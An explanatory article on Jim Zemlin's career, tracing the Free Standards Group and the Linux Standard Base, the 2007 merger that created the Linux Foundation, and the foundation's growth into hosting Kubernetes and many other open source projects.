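# Jim Zemlin: from the Free Standards Group to leading the Linux Foundation

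## Early career and the Free Standards Group, 2004 to 2006

Jim Zemlin is an American technology executive who came to open source software through marketing. He became executive director of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open source projects, when it was created in 2007, and he still held that title in February 2026 (Linux Foundation, 2026). Before that, he spent almost three years at the Free Standards Group, a much smaller organization that aimed to keep the many versions of Linux compatible with one another.

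### Open source and the companies that pay for it

Anyone may use, study, change and share the code of open source software under a public licence. The Linux kernel is among the best-known examples. A kernel is the core of an operating system. It divides the processor and memory among running programs and controls the hardware. Linus Torvalds began the Linux kernel in 1991, and developers from many companies now write it.

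Most people need more than a kernel, so companies and volunteer communities add libraries (ready-made code that other programs use), commands and an installer, and publish the result as a Linux distribution. Red Hat and SUSE built businesses on their distributions, while Debian is a community project. They all use much the same kernel, but each picks its own versions of the other parts, and those choices created the problem Zemlin took on in 2004.

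Zemlin told InternetNews in 2008, in the profile *Jim Zemlin*, that competitors would pay for a shared nonprofit because they would rather split the cost of projects that are long and difficult, need coordination and give nobody much of a competitive edge. A distributor gains little from keeping its basic libraries in an unusual place, and it loses customers if the programs they need do not run on Linux at all. Trust also matters, because Red Hat would be unlikely to adopt a standard that SUSE had written for itself, and vice versa.

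Companies from different sides of the market made versions of this argument in *Linux Standard for Software Development Moves Closer to Reality* (2000), the press release announcing the Free Standards Group's founding. Ransom Love, who ran the distributor Caldera, wrote that a common standard would leave distributors free to add features without breaking applications. SAP, which sold business software, expected to support more distributions at the same level of quality.

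### Corio and Covalent

The earliest employer in Zemlin's published biographies is Corio, an application service provider. Corio ran business software on its own machines and rented it to customers, much like today's cloud software companies. According to his author biography at InformIT, a technology publisher's site, Zemlin was on Corio's "founding management team" and the company went public in July 2000. That description is safer than "co-founder", since Kalio's *Management Team*, a page from a later company, credits one of Kalio's co-founders with founding Corio and serving as its chief executive.

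In The Inquirer's *Legends of Linux Part 4*, an interview for the system's 25th anniversary, Zemlin said his first memory of Linux in business was of a meeting at which someone asked staff at the hosting company Corio about their Linux strategy. Corio ran its software on systems such as Solaris, Sun Microsystems' version of Unix, and everyone laughed and asked who ran anything worthwhile on Linux. The story deserves a little caution because he told it about sixteen years later and it suits his later career so neatly. The Solaris detail is at least consistent with InternetNews's *Corio and Sun Strengthen Tie*, which reported that the two companies were marketing partners.

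In 2000 Zemlin became vice president of marketing at Covalent Technologies, which sold products and services for Apache, an open source program that delivers web pages to browsers. Covalent worked closely with the Apache Software Foundation, the nonprofit behind the program. By 2004 he had spent about four years marketing products that, like those of Linux distributors, had a core anyone could download for free.

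Official biographies also mention mobile computing. His biography on the Sched site for a 2026 open source conference in Korea lists mobile computing, cloud computing and open source as the three trends of his career. His jobs at Corio and Covalent explain the references to cloud computing and open source respectively, but neither this biography nor InformIT's lists an employer for the mobile work. The mention of mobile computing may refer to the Linux Foundation's dealings with companies that make mobile devices.

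### The first employee

Two existing projects incorporated as the Free Standards Group in May 2000. One was the Linux Standard Base (LSB), begun in 1998 to let the same application run on many distributions. The other worked on support for the world's languages. The group had no employees for its first four years.

On 11 May, Free Standards Group chair Daniel Quinlan announced Zemlin's appointment to members in *please welcome Jim Zemlin as our new Executive Director* (Quinlan, 2004). Quinlan had served on the search committee with Ralf Flaxa, Roger So and Dirk Hohndel. The committee began looking in January and unanimously recommended Zemlin, and the board appointed him after more interviews and discussion. He would be the group's first employee. Quinlan described the job as "getting our standards deployed, growing our membership, and managing it all", a list that did not include writing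 the standards. He also quoted a former Covalent developer who had called Zemlin "a minimum-BS marketing guy". Quinlan apologised that the press release had gone out before members heard the news.

The Free Standards Group's slides *Safeguarding the Future of Linux Through Standards* (November 2004) describe how the group divided its work. The board made the final decisions, Zemlin was responsible for operations, and working groups handled technical subjects, including the LSB, printing and accessibility. The top tier of corporate members included HP, IBM and Intel, the second included Red Hat, SUSE and Sun, and the third included Dell and Debian.

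Early in 2005, Zemlin described his priorities to Lyman in *ISVs keep Linux Standard Base rolling*. His first task had been to get version 2.0 of the LSB published and win the support of the major distributors. The next was to bring in independent software vendors, which write applications and sell them separately from the operating system. By then he had a chief technology officer, Arthur Tyde, and a marketing director, Amanda McPherson. Ian Murdock, the founder of Debian, later took over as chief technology officer and led the LSB work.

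### How the Linux Standard Base worked

Software companies usually ship applications as binaries, which are files of machine instructions compiled from source code. When a program runs, it calls functions in libraries on the customer's computer, and it may fail if a distribution has an older library in which a function is missing or behaves differently. Distributions also differed in where they kept files and how they installed software. According to an article from USENIX, the computing systems association, vendors had to choose among more than 250 distributions. The industry had reason to worry because the commercial versions of Unix had become so different that software makers had to adapt their programs to each one.

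The LSB's remedy started with a written specification that listed the libraries, functions and commands a compliant distribution had to supply. It also fixed the application binary interface (ABI), the exact form in which compiled programs and libraries exchange calls and data. Distributors could add whatever else they liked. The Free Standards Group (2004) announced version 2.0 in September, four months after Zemlin's appointment. This version added an ABI for C++, which the group said was the language most applications were written in, and covered several more types of processor.

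Distributors then ran the group's test suites on their systems, and any distributor whose system passed could claim compliance. To be certified, a distributor also had to file its results with the Free Standards Group, after which it could print the LSB mark on its packaging, according to a 2006 reply in the mailing-list thread *Linux distributions and LSB certification/compliance status*. Application vendors built their programs to use only the interfaces on the list and shipped private copies of any other library they needed.

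Suppose a company sells an accounting program to customers on three distributions, each with two releases in use. Without a standard, the company has to build for, test on and support six systems, and every new release adds another. With the LSB, it looks for the newest version of the standard that all six systems meet. Murdock (2006) was compiling a public table to help vendors find this "highest common denominator". If that version is 3.0, the company builds its program once (or once for each type of processor, because the ABI differs between them) and sells the same file to everybody.

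Michael Kobar, chief technology officer of the small vendor Lymeware, told Lyman that his company no longer had to repackage its software for each distribution or even test it, because the distributors had already done the testing. Covalent, Zemlin's old employer, also endorsed version 2.0, citing the lower cost of adapting programs to other systems.

The claim about testing was the weak point. A former Canonical representative on the LSB committee wrote in LWN's *Comments on "Debian dropping the Linux Standard Base"* (2015) that he had argued the point with Murdock and Zemlin in the mid-2000s. He told them that a software vendor would still have to test on every distribution its customers might use, and would get the support calls when someone installed its program on a certified system it had never tried. He wanted an alliance in which vendors and distributors passed customers' problems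 to each other. This is one person's memory, posted under a user name a decade later, but it is consistent with what vendors did at the time.

### Results by 2006

The LSB did well among distributors. eWeek's *Free Standards Group Releases LSB 3.0* listed Red Hat, Novell (by then the owner of SUSE), an alliance of nine Debian-based members and the Asian distribution Asianux as adopters of the 2005 version. When the Free Standards Group announced version 3.1 in April 2006, with its first desktop standard, it said that the distributions pledging support covered "the vast majority of the Linux market". LWN's *Weekly Edition for August 31, 2006* later confirmed that most of the major distributions had done the work to comply.

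The same issue of LWN, a news site that Linux developers read closely, reported only two certified applications, the media player RealPlayer and the database MySQL. They had just become the first to be certified, eight years after the project's launch, and both already ran on Linux. LWN thought the real test was whether the standard would attract a program that had never been available on Linux, and it knew of none so far. Zemlin had told Lyman some eighteen months earlier that the LSB was "reaching critical mass", which was fair for the distributors but premature for the software vendors.

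A year before those certifications, LWN's editor looked for applications aimed at LSB systems and found only one, apart from the LSB's own samples. In *The relevance of the Linux Standard Base* (2005), he reported that vendors were instead certifying their products for particular distributions, which the project's founders had set out to prevent. He still credited the LSB with drawing distributions closer together and making distributors notice where they diverged. That seems right, though the LSB's contribution is hard to measure, since he also credited the shared kernel and free licences, which let good ideas spread quickly between distributions.

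Ulrich Drepper was harsher. He maintained glibc, the basic C library on which nearly every Linux program depends, and worked at Red Hat, a member of the group. In *Do You Still Think the LSB Has Some Value?*, he wrote that the people who believed in the standard had fallen for the advertising of those who made money from it, and that the tests for version 3 had produced a long list of bug reports. His complaint about the tests matters more than the insult, because a vendor could skip its own testing only if the LSB's tests were sound.

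Packaging was the largest gap. Distributions deliver software in packages, which also list the other software a program needs. A package manager installs, tracks and removes them. Red Hat, Novell and Mandriva used the RPM format, while Debian and Ubuntu used the format handled by their tool dpkg. The LSB specified RPM, but in *Linux Standard Base plans cross-format package API*, Murdock admitted to Byfield that the specification hardly went beyond the RPM of five years earlier, before package managers could fetch missing components by themselves. Debian users had to convert LSB packages with a separate tool. Vendors could write their own installers, but those could not check what was on the system or register what they had added with the package manager.

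In December 2006, weeks before it merged with Open Source Development Labs to form the Linux Foundation, the Free Standards Group met distributors and software vendors in Berlin to address the problem of incompatible package formats. Nobody expected the distributors to give up their formats. Murdock proposed a common programming interface through which any installer could work with any package manager, and representatives of Red Hat, Novell, Debian and Ubuntu agreed in principle. He hoped to see it in the main distributions by early 2008.

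It did not get that far. In *RFC*, a February 2008 message to the LSB mailing list, Licquia (2008) reported a few meetings that had reaffirmed the need for the interface "but little actual work". In a later discussion, *LSB Package API*, the developer Richard Hughes predicted that no distribution would support it. Zemlin told InternetNews in 2008 that packaging was "not a technical issue to solve" and that everyone had a different approach and could not settle on one. "I'm not the cop here on this stuff," he added. The group could publish a specification and lend out a logo, but it could not make distributors change anything.

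### What became of the standard

The Linux Foundation inherited the LSB and kept issuing new versions. A commenter on LWN who had worked on it for the foundation from about 2008 called it a trailing standard. He wrote that committees debated each change until they reached consensus, and by then the distributions had moved on. He also described pressure from management to satisfy paying companies when they pushed for features that no distribution would accept. His account is not neutral, because he had failed to get his own plan adopted, to generate the standard semi-automatically from what distributions were shipping. But the slowness he describes would hamper any standard that follows frequently released software.

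By July 2015, the list of certified applications had grown from two to eight, from six companies. Didier Raboud, who maintained Debian's LSB packages, gave that count to his fellow Debian developers in *Debian LSB compliance* (Raboud, 2015) and noted that only one of the eight used LSB version 4 or later. He knew of nobody in Debian who checked whether all the required interfaces were present, and when he raised the subject at the project's conference the year before, he got the impression that "roughly noone cares". That September, he reported in *Status of the src:lsb package* that Debian had stopped building the compatibility packages, except for two small ones that other software still used.

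The last version of the LSB, 5.0, came out in 2015. ISO/IEC (2021), the international standards bodies, reissued the standard that October, after the project had ended, from a text the Linux Foundation had prepared. Red Hat stopped following the specification with version 8 of its enterprise distribution and dropped the LSB packages from version 9 because, it said, the LSB had "no functioning standard body". Red Hat now encourages software vendors to list the components they need in their RPM packages.

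## The 2007 merger that created the Linux Foundation

The Free Standards Group merged with Open Source Development Labs (OSDL), which began as a computer laboratory. HP, Intel, IBM and NEC announced it in August 2000 as a nonprofit for developers who were making Linux suitable for large companies, according to Webster (2000), in *Industry Leaders HP, INTEL, IBM, and NEC Forming Open Source Development Lab*. The four companies promised equipment as well as money, because few independent developers owned the big servers that large companies used. The laboratory opened west of Portland, Oregon, in January 2001. It had 19 sponsors and more than $24 million by then, and its first job was to help Linux run efficiently on machines with sixteen processors, according to ESJ's *OSDL is Open for Business* (2001). One of the sponsors was Covalent, Zemlin's employer at the time.

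### OSDL and the cuts of December 2006

Linus Torvalds, OSDL's best-known employee, joined in June 2003. He took leave from the chip maker Transmeta to become the first OSDL fellow, which let him work on Linux full time, according to LinuxDevices' *Linus Torvalds, on leave from Transmeta, joins OSDL as "fellow"* (2003). OSDL also ran working groups in which companies set out what Linux needed for particular markets, such as telephone networks or data centres. Top-tier members each got a seat on the board. *Novell Joins OSDL Million-Dollar Club* (Wagner, 2003) reported that Novell took the last of those seats in December 2003, at $1 million a year.

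On 4 December 2006 OSDL dismissed nine people and kept 19. Its chief executive, Stuart Cohen, resigned, and the chief financial officer, Mike Temple, took charge as chief operating officer. *OSDL Shifts Focus, Cuts Staff* (Taft, 2006) cites unnamed sources who said the cuts had left the offices in Beaverton, near Portland, a "ghost town". An insider quoted in CRN's *OSDL Slims Down, CEO Exits* said OSDL had 35 staff before the cuts, though OSDL's own numbers add up to 28.

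Temple explained the decision to Shankland (2006) in *Linux lab cuts staff, focuses on legal issues*. The board thought that Linux had become mainstream and that companies could now manage some of their joint work without OSDL. Engineers would stop defining whole categories of Linux and look for specific software that nobody had written yet. The money saved would go to legal work, which the members valued.

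OSDL was also dropping work it had not finished. One of the nine was Bill Weinberg, who represented OSDL in a working group on Linux for mobile phones. He said that the group had been "poised to charge into 2007 with a large agenda" and that he could not tell what would happen to its plans, according to LinuxDevices' *Open Source Development Labs reorgs, refocuses* (2006).

The merger announcement came exactly seven weeks after the cuts, although reports at the time said six. In *OSDL, FSG Merge to Create Linux Foundation* (Galli, 2007), Zemlin said that Cohen's resignation was "totally unrelated" to the merger, and Temple had already described the resignation as independent of the layoffs. Zemlin said in LinuxDevices' *Executive Interview* (2007) that the two groups had been discussing how to work together or join forces "for some time". They may therefore have been talking when Cohen left,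 but the timing does not show that one event caused the other. Cohen's departure did leave OSDL with only an interim leader when it came time to choose who would run the combined organization.

### The agreement and the new staff

LinuxDevices reported in *Top Linux foundations merge* (2007) that the two groups had been competing for dues from much the same companies, and wondered why they had taken so long to combine. Andrew Updegrove, a director of the Free Standards Group whose law firm advised it, reported in *Joining Forces* (2007) that the groups signed the agreement on the afternoon of Sunday, 21 January 2007. They announced the merger publicly on 22 January, but both memberships still had to approve it, which they did in February.

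Eight companies became founding platinum members, the highest tier: Fujitsu, Hitachi, HP, IBM, Intel, NEC, Novell and Oracle. All except Oracle had been on OSDL's board in December. Oracle's head of Linux engineering, Wim Coekaerts, had said in 2006 that the company did not need OSDL because it already knew how to deal with Linux developers, according to Datamation. Red Hat also joined, but not as a platinum member, and there were more than 70 members in total.

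Zemlin became executive director and stayed in San Francisco. The foundation also kept OSDL's offices in Beaverton and Tokyo, and had staff in Indiana and Moscow. Byfield reported in *FSG and OSDL to merge; form Linux Foundation* that it would have about 45 full-time contractors. Zemlin said he had no immediate plans to dismiss anyone or end any projects.

In his April *Liaison Report*, Stoughton (2007) told the international standards committees that worked with the Free Standards Group that they could treat the merger as a change of name. He added that the executive staff was "largely that of the Free Standards Group". The list of managers that Updegrove published supports this for several of the top jobs. Zemlin, the chief technology officer Ian Murdock and the marketing director Amanda McPherson had all come from the group. But Diane Peters, the general counsel, and Tom Hanrahan, the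 director of engineering, came from OSDL. The other two managers were Dan Kohn, the chief operating officer, and Takashi Kunai, who ran the Japanese office.

A committee dealing with the LSB needed to know only that the name had changed, but describing the merger as a change of name leaves out Torvalds, the legal programmes and most of the money. Open IT Strategies' *Who runs the Linux Foundation?* (2007) called the merger a "friendly bailout" of OSDL by the smaller Free Standards Group. The author thought the new foundation had taken its rules from the Free Standards Group and most of its leaders from OSDL. That is a fair description of the board, but less so of the staff.

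Later accounts often get the merger's date wrong. Linux Magazine's *Promoting Adoption*, an interview with Zemlin after a 2019 conference, put it in 2000, and Wikipedia's *Linux Foundation* made the same mistake in March 2022. The foundation may have encouraged the error by counting its age from OSDL's creation. Perlow's *The Linux Foundation* (2020), published on the foundation's website, celebrated a 20th anniversary and said that OSDL had changed its name to the Linux Foundation. That account may have a legal basis, since the foundation is an Oregon corporation under its *Amended and Restated Bylaws* (2024) and OSDL was based in Oregon. But in 2000 the two predecessors were separate organizations that had just started.

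The other common error is overstating Zemlin's time at the Linux Foundation. Slashdot's *Jim Zemlin, 'Head Janitor of Open Source,' Marks 20 Years At Linux Foundation*, from November 2024, quotes him as speaking of "20 years of working here". He had then led the foundation for just under 18 years. The total reaches 20 only if it includes his time at the Free Standards Group, where he started in May 2004.

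### Promote, protect and standardize

Zemlin began his case for the foundation with the market. In the Linux Foundation's (2007) announcement, he said: "Computing is entering a world dominated by two platforms: Linux and Windows." He told Byfield that persuading businesses to take open source seriously had become a "slam-dunk", so the two groups needed a new purpose. He told LinuxDevices he expected Linux and Microsoft to be competing in data centres, on desktops and inside other devices within five years.

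Describing the market as a duopoly of Windows and Linux was an oversimplification. Twenty months later, InternetNews still counted Unix and makers of embedded operating systems among Linux's competitors. But the argument only required Windows to be a strong enough rival that companies selling Linux had more to gain by working together against it, which was plausible in the server market.

He credited Microsoft with promoting Windows well, defending it legally and maintaining a certified standard that everybody understood. "Microsoft spends a lot of money protecting its Windows platform," he told Babcock (2007) in *Linux Foundation Formed With Backing From HP, IBM, Intel*, and said the foundation would do the same.

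Microsoft could do all this because it owned Windows and collected the revenue, but nobody owned Linux in that sense. If Novell paid to defend the kernel against a patent claim, Red Hat would benefit without paying, and if IBM spoke for Linux, customers would hear a sales pitch for IBM. Zemlin's answer was a neutral body, funded by all the companies that stood to gain, that could represent the platform "without any one company hawking its goods".

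The work the foundation had inherited also fell under the three verbs. To promote Linux, the foundation answered competitors' attacks and held events where developers, companies and users could meet. Most of the protection work came from OSDL. The foundation managed the Linux trademark, sponsored a legal defence fund and ran the Patent Commons, to which companies could contribute patents to help defend Linux. It also paid Torvalds and other kernel developers. Standardization covered the LSB and a website for application developers.

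The comparison with Microsoft works better for some of these than for others. A group of companies can hire lawyers and publicists much as one company can, but standards are different. Microsoft decides what goes into Windows, while the foundation had to persuade each distributor separately. The Free Standards Group had already faced that problem with packaging, and merging with OSDL gave Zemlin no new power to solve it.

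Michael Goulde, an analyst at Forrester Research, told Galli that the industry had been "down this path before" with Unix, through a common specification and the Open Software Foundation, which produced a vendor-neutral version called OSF/1. He still thought the merger was the right move. He said that Linux's licence let anyone develop, use and improve the software, and that the new effort was "truly vendor-neutral". The licence is the stronger reason, since the Unix effort had also aimed for neutrality.

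George Weiss of Gartner was more cautious. He told Byfield that he had "a great deal of trust in Jim Zemlin", who had handled the LSB better than his predecessors, but he doubted that OSDL had been effective. He wanted the foundation to be more open towards developers and to set clear goals within a few months. He said that if nobody heard from it for another 12 to 15 months, "you can write them off".

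The foundation faced its first public test in June 2007, when it held a four-day summit on Google's campus in California. LWN's *The Linux Foundation collaboration summit* described an unusual mixture of kernel developers, executives, lawyers and large corporate users. The editor wrote that the foundation had only a short time to prove itself worth its fees, but that most people there seemed to agree it had made a good start. He had moderated a panel at the event, so he was not a detached observer. Still, the summit he described offered the sort of contact with developers that Weiss had asked for.

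### Torvalds and his employer

Zemlin's first priority for the foundation was the independence of Torvalds and other kernel maintainers, because they decide which changes enter the kernel. Developers at many companies send their work to maintainers, each responsible for one part of the code. More than 100 maintainers collect changes in their own repositories, and Torvalds normally makes the final decision when he pulls their work into the main repository.

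In InternetNews's *Jim Zemlin*, Zemlin said that Linux worked partly because its final decision maker, Linus Torvalds, was not employed by any of the competitors. If Torvalds worked for Red Hat and turned down a feature that Novell wanted, Novell could never be sure that his reasons were purely technical. Other developers' employers matter less. Andrew Morton, one of the most senior kernel maintainers, left an OSDL-sponsored job in August 2006 to continue his Linux work at Google, according to Babcock, although Shankland still listed him among OSDL's staff that December.

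The arrangement has a weakness, since the competitors pay the neutral employer. It works only if the foundation can afford to lose any one company's money, which is one reason Zemlin wanted a broader membership.

Although the foundation pays Torvalds, Zemlin has never been his technical superior. According to the 2007 announcement, the foundation "does not build Linux". Torvalds told the New York Times by email that the wider issues were not his concern: "I literally just sit in my basement and do technical management." Several years later, in a Chicago speech reported by Datamation, Zemlin said he used to introduce himself as Torvalds's boss, but that this was not really what he did and he was "just Linus Torvalds' janitor".

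The kernel developers' own plan for replacing Torvalds is better evidence than the joke. If he could no longer do the job and had not arranged a handover, the organizer of their latest annual summit would have 72 hours to start a discussion with the maintainers invited to it. If the organizer could not, the task would fall to the chair of the Technical Advisory Board, which kernel developers elect to represent them to the foundation. The maintainers would consider who should run the main repository and announce the next steps within two weeks. The Linux kernel documentation's *Linux kernel project continuity* gives Zemlin no vote and has the foundation "support and implement" the plan, with guidance from the advisory board.

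According to Slashdot's *Kernel Community Drafts a Plan For Replacing Linus Torvalds*, Torvalds said the subject came up partly because his previous contract with the foundation ended in the third quarter of 2025. The foundation could decide whether to keep paying him, but the developers would decide whose version of the kernel to treat as the main one.

### The board and the first twenty months

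In January 2007 Zemlin told Galli that individuals would be able to hold up to five of the 15 seats on the new board. The foundation named its directors on 27 March. Open IT Strategies worked out how the seats corresponded to the dues:

| Membership | Annual dues | Seats | Directors from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $500,000 | 8 | Fujitsu, Hitachi, HP, IBM, Intel, NEC, Novell, Oracle |
| Gold | $200,000 | 3 | AMD, Motorola, NetApp |
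| Silver | $20,000 | 1 | Bank of America |
| At large | none | 3 | James Bottomley, Mark Shuttleworth, Andrew Updegrove |

All but the three at-large directors represented a paying company. Bottomley, a kernel developer, represented the Technical Advisory Board, and Shuttleworth had founded the Ubuntu distribution. Zemlin said the board brought together every group with a stake in Linux. LinuxDevices' *Linux Foundation names board of directors* (2007) was more critical, pointing out that most of the directors were executives of multibillion-dollar companies and that none came from a pure community project such as Debian. A year later, the Linux Foundation (2008) listed 16 directors, at most four of whom represented anyone other than a member company. "Up to five" was accurate as a limit, but a reader in January 2007 could easily have expected more such directors.

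In autumn 2008, about twenty months after the merger, Zemlin told InternetNews that things had "gone better than I would have expected". He said the board had more people from smaller organizations and companies could join for as little as $5,000. InternetNews compared that with a $1 million cost to join OSDL, which exaggerates the change because $1 million was the price of OSDL's top tier. *OSDL Restructures at The Expense of Employees*, from December 2006, more carefully described $1 million as the most that any member paid. The fair comparison is with the Linux Foundation's platinum tier, which also guaranteed a board seat and cost half as much.

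Zemlin wanted to spread the foundation's income so that "no single entity dominates the organization". At the 2007 rates, the eight platinum members together paid $4 million a year, as much as 800 companies paying $5,000 each. Each platinum member paid the same amount, so he had achieved this aim, but the eight together still held more than half the seats on the first board.

InternetNews quoted two members, both from the platinum tier. Novell's Justin Steinman said he was "very satisfied" with the foundation and pleased with the direction Zemlin had taken it. Oracle's spokesperson said that the foundation tried to stay neutral and did not behave as if it owned Linux development, and that developers' opinion of it was "neutral to positive". Neither company was likely to publicly criticize an organization it helped to govern. Oracle's approval still carries some weight, because the company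 had declined to join OSDL.

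## How the Linux Foundation grew beyond Linux

In 2007 the members paid for a neutral organization that would promote and protect Linux and leave the code to its developers. The same arrangement could work for other software, and over the next decade companies came to the foundation with programs for data centres, cars, banks and telephone networks. According to the Linux Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), the foundation served nearly 1,500 project communities by the end of 2025, and only about 2% of them dealt with the Linux kernel.

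### How a hosted project works

A project hosted by the foundation often begins inside one company that wants its rivals to adopt its program and share the work of developing it. The open source licence lets them copy and change the code. But the company still owns the program's name, picks its maintainers and may be able to put later versions under a stricter licence, so a rival takes a risk by building a product on it. Nithya Ruff, who chairs the foundation's board, calls software that a single organization dominates "stadiumware".

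The company reduces that risk by transferring the project's trademark to the Linux Foundation or to LF Projects, LLC, which the foundation set up to keep each project's assets and debts separate. Copyright usually stays with the people who wrote the code, or their employers, who license it to everyone. Some projects also ask contributors to sign an agreement setting out the rights they grant. In 2025, 6,126 individuals and 304 companies signed one through the foundation's system. Zemlin told Linux Magazine in 2019 that the foundation had several lawyers on staff to manage the projects' governance and intellectual property.

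The trademark matters because anyone may copy the code and start a competing version, but only the trademark's owner can decide which version uses the name. Linux is an exception to the usual arrangement because Torvalds owns its trademark.

Large projects keep business and technical decisions apart. Companies that pay for the project sit on a governing board, which sets the budget and plans the marketing. Developers sit on a technical committee, which decides what goes into the software. A company that wants to sponsor such a project normally joins the Linux Foundation and then pays separate dues to the project. Many smaller projects have no budget of their own and need only the technical committee.

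The foundation provides services such as accounting, contracts, legal advice, training and software for managing contributions, which each project would otherwise have to arrange itself. In 2025 its staff also ran 229 events with more than 118,000 attendees. A project with five developers can therefore hold a conference session or accept a sponsor's money without first creating a nonprofit.

Transferring a project to the Linux Foundation can take several months. On 2 April 2026 the foundation announced that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase would contribute x402, a protocol for making payments over the web, and named more than 20 companies that had expressed support. The Linux Foundation (2026) reported on 14 July that Coinbase had completed the transfer and that the new x402 Foundation was operating under formal governance.

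### Kubernetes, from Google to its contributors

Kubernetes manages containers, which are packages that contain an application and the libraries it needs. It starts containers on a group of computers, restarts any that fail and moves work to other machines when one breaks down. Containers ease the problem the LSB was meant to solve, because an application packaged with its own libraries depends much less on the Linux distribution it runs on.

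Google's engineers started Kubernetes and published the code in 2014. Other cloud companies had good reason to use it, but also to worry about depending on a competitor. In July 2015, when version 1.0 came out, Google gave Kubernetes to the Linux Foundation, which created the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) to host it and related projects. The Linux Foundation now owns the Kubernetes trademark.

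The CNCF's charter put a governing board in charge of the budget and marketing. The board makes no technical decisions, except that it agrees on the CNCF's overall scope with the Technical Oversight Committee, which decides what projects to accept. The paying companies could not overrule the committee, but they had a large say in its membership because the governing board chose six of the original nine members.

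Kubernetes also has its own steering committee of seven, elected by its contributors. No more than two members may work for the same employer, and specialist groups make most of the decisions about code. If Google wanted a feature that would work only on its own cloud, maintainers from other companies could reject it. Google could then add the feature to its own copy, but to sell its version under the Kubernetes name, a company has to pass the CNCF's conformance tests.

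This gives the foundation a power it didn't have with the LSB. Customers bought Red Hat or Ubuntu with or without the LSB mark, but cloud companies want to use the Kubernetes name, so they have more reason to pass the tests.

The Linux Foundation has also kept some authority. The CNCF's charter gives the Linux Foundation custody of the CNCF's money and the final say over its use. It also sets an administrative fee of 9% on the first $1 million of receipts and 6% on the rest, or $330,000 on receipts of $5 million. In June 2025, according to the CNCF (2025), the Linux Foundation named Jonathan Bryce as the CNCF's executive director and put him and Chris Aniszczyk, the chief technology officer, in charge of all the Linux Foundation's largest cloud and infrastructure projects.

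### The portfolio and the janitor

Zemlin describes the foundation's many projects as a portfolio. Any technology may fade, however important it looks, and a foundation tied to one would fade with it. All Global News' *Jim Zemlin on Portfolio Approach to Linux Foundation Projects* reports that he relies on technical leaders within each project to keep its development moving, and on a common set of tools to help all the projects last. When work on the LSB stopped, for example, the foundation still had plenty of other work.

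The foundation's collection of projects is only partly like an investor's portfolio, because investors risk money on the companies they choose. According to *How Does the Linux Foundation Work and What Does it Do?* (Wladawsky-Berger, 2024), Zemlin said in a December 2023 speech in Tokyo that the foundation considers whether a project would make a large difference, whether it needs a neutral home and whether the foundation can raise enough money to support it. If sponsors pay for the projects, the foundation can add many without risking much of its own money on any of them. But software that everybody depends on may find no sponsor, because no company sees it as its own responsibility.

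In the same speech he called the foundation's staff "the supporting cast or the janitors of open source", broadening his earlier joke about being Torvalds's janitor. In the 2014 Chicago speech that Datamation covered, he had explained the joke by saying that his job was "keeping the halls clean" so that others could write code. In Tokyo he added that some developers think the foundation takes money, wastes it and claims credit for their work.

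"Janitor" fairly describes Zemlin's part in technical decisions. He told the Tokyo audience that almost none of the developers worked for him, so he had to lead by influence rather than by giving orders. The word is less accurate for the Linux Foundation itself, which owns trademarks, controls bank accounts and decides what to take on.

### From Linux to cloud computing and beyond

The foundation grew slowly at first. Its revenue was $7.5 million in 2007, according to The Information, a technology news site, and just over $9.6 million in 2010, according to Computerwoche's *Nonprofit open source organizations booming*. Most of its work in those years still concerned Linux.

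In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, a library that much of the web used to encrypt traffic. An attacker could send a server a short message, claim it was a long one and ask the server to repeat it. The server would fill out its reply with whatever was next to the message in its memory, which might include passwords. A handful of people maintained OpenSSL, although some of the world's richest companies relied on it.

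The foundation responded with the Core Infrastructure Initiative, which raised millions of dollars for OpenSSL and other neglected projects. Datamation's report presents this as the foundation stepping in where the market had failed. Unlike the foundation's usual projects, OpenSSL had not been donated to it, and the funding did not depend on a transfer. The initiative also partly addressed the weakness in the portfolio approach, though sponsors came forward only after a disaster.

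*Jim Zemlin Explains how the Linux Foundation Scales Beyond Just Linux* (Kerner, 2015) lists organizations that the foundation had helped to set up by September 2015: the Cloud Foundry Foundation, for a system that runs business applications; the Node.js Foundation, for software that runs JavaScript on servers; the Open Container Initiative, which standardizes containers; the networking project OpenDaylight; and Let's Encrypt, which issues free security certificates to websites. Kerner thought the result was in some respects "Foundation as a Service", but added that this was not Zemlin's aim. Zemlin had no plans to rename the foundation, because he thought the name Linux carried a valuable reputation.

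Hosting more projects changed the Linux Foundation's staff, as tax filings collected by ProPublica show. In 2013, none of its best-paid employees had a job title that named a project. By 2017, six of the best-paid employees were running individual projects or groups of projects, including Cloud Foundry, the blockchain project Hyperledger and the CNCF. Dan Kohn, who headed the CNCF, had been the Linux Foundation's chief operating officer in 2007. Revenue more than doubled in two years, from $39.3 million in 2015 to $81.6 million in 2017.

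The OpenInfra Foundation merged into the Linux Foundation in 2025. It was created in 2012 for OpenStack, a system for building clouds that Rackspace and NASA had started two years earlier, and took its later name as it added other projects. Bryce, one of OpenStack's creators, continued to lead it after the merger, alongside the CNCF. OpenStack and Kubernetes can work together, but companies may also choose between them for some jobs, and the Linux Foundation now hosts both. In its March newsletter, the Linux Foundation (2026) also reported the addition of the React Foundation, for a library that developers use to build websites.

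### Size in 2024 and 2025

The foundation had 2,126 members in 2025, up from just over 70 at the merger. The Linux Foundation's *Annual Report 2023* (2023) reported 1,133 project communities, and by 2025 there were nearly 1,500. Of the 2025 total, 17% produced standards or specifications rather than software, and a few dealt with open data or hardware.

For 2025 the foundation forecast revenue of $311.3 million and spending of $284.8 million. Memberships and donations supplied 43% of the revenue, services to projects 27%, events 19% and training just under 10%. The latest tax filing, for 2024, lists revenue of $220.7 million and spending of $204.4 million. The difference between the two revenue figures is not a measure of one year's growth, because the annual reports and tax filings count revenue differently. After the merger, the foundation had about 45 full-time contractors. Civic Intelligence's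 copy of the 2024 filing lists 300 employees.

Some of Zemlin's own numbers should be treated with caution. In Tokyo he estimated the value of a year's open source development at more than $25 billion by multiplying 600,000 developers by an average salary of $43,000. But the foundation's 2025 annual report counts 100,182 developers actively contributing to its projects. With that number, the same calculation gives $4.3 billion, and it still assumes they all work on open source full time.

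Zemlin's title changed from executive director to CEO early in 2026. The Linux Foundation used the old title in a press release on 24 February, and the new one appeared in the x402 announcement on 2 April. Zemlin was still using it in July.

### Who chooses the directors

The foundation has a good claim to being vendor-neutral, if that means no single competitor controls it. The directors listed in its 2025 annual report include one from each of 18 companies, among them Google, Meta, Huawei and Oracle. Microsoft, the rival Zemlin rallied members against in 2007, also has a seat. It is less clear how much say individuals have when the companies agree.

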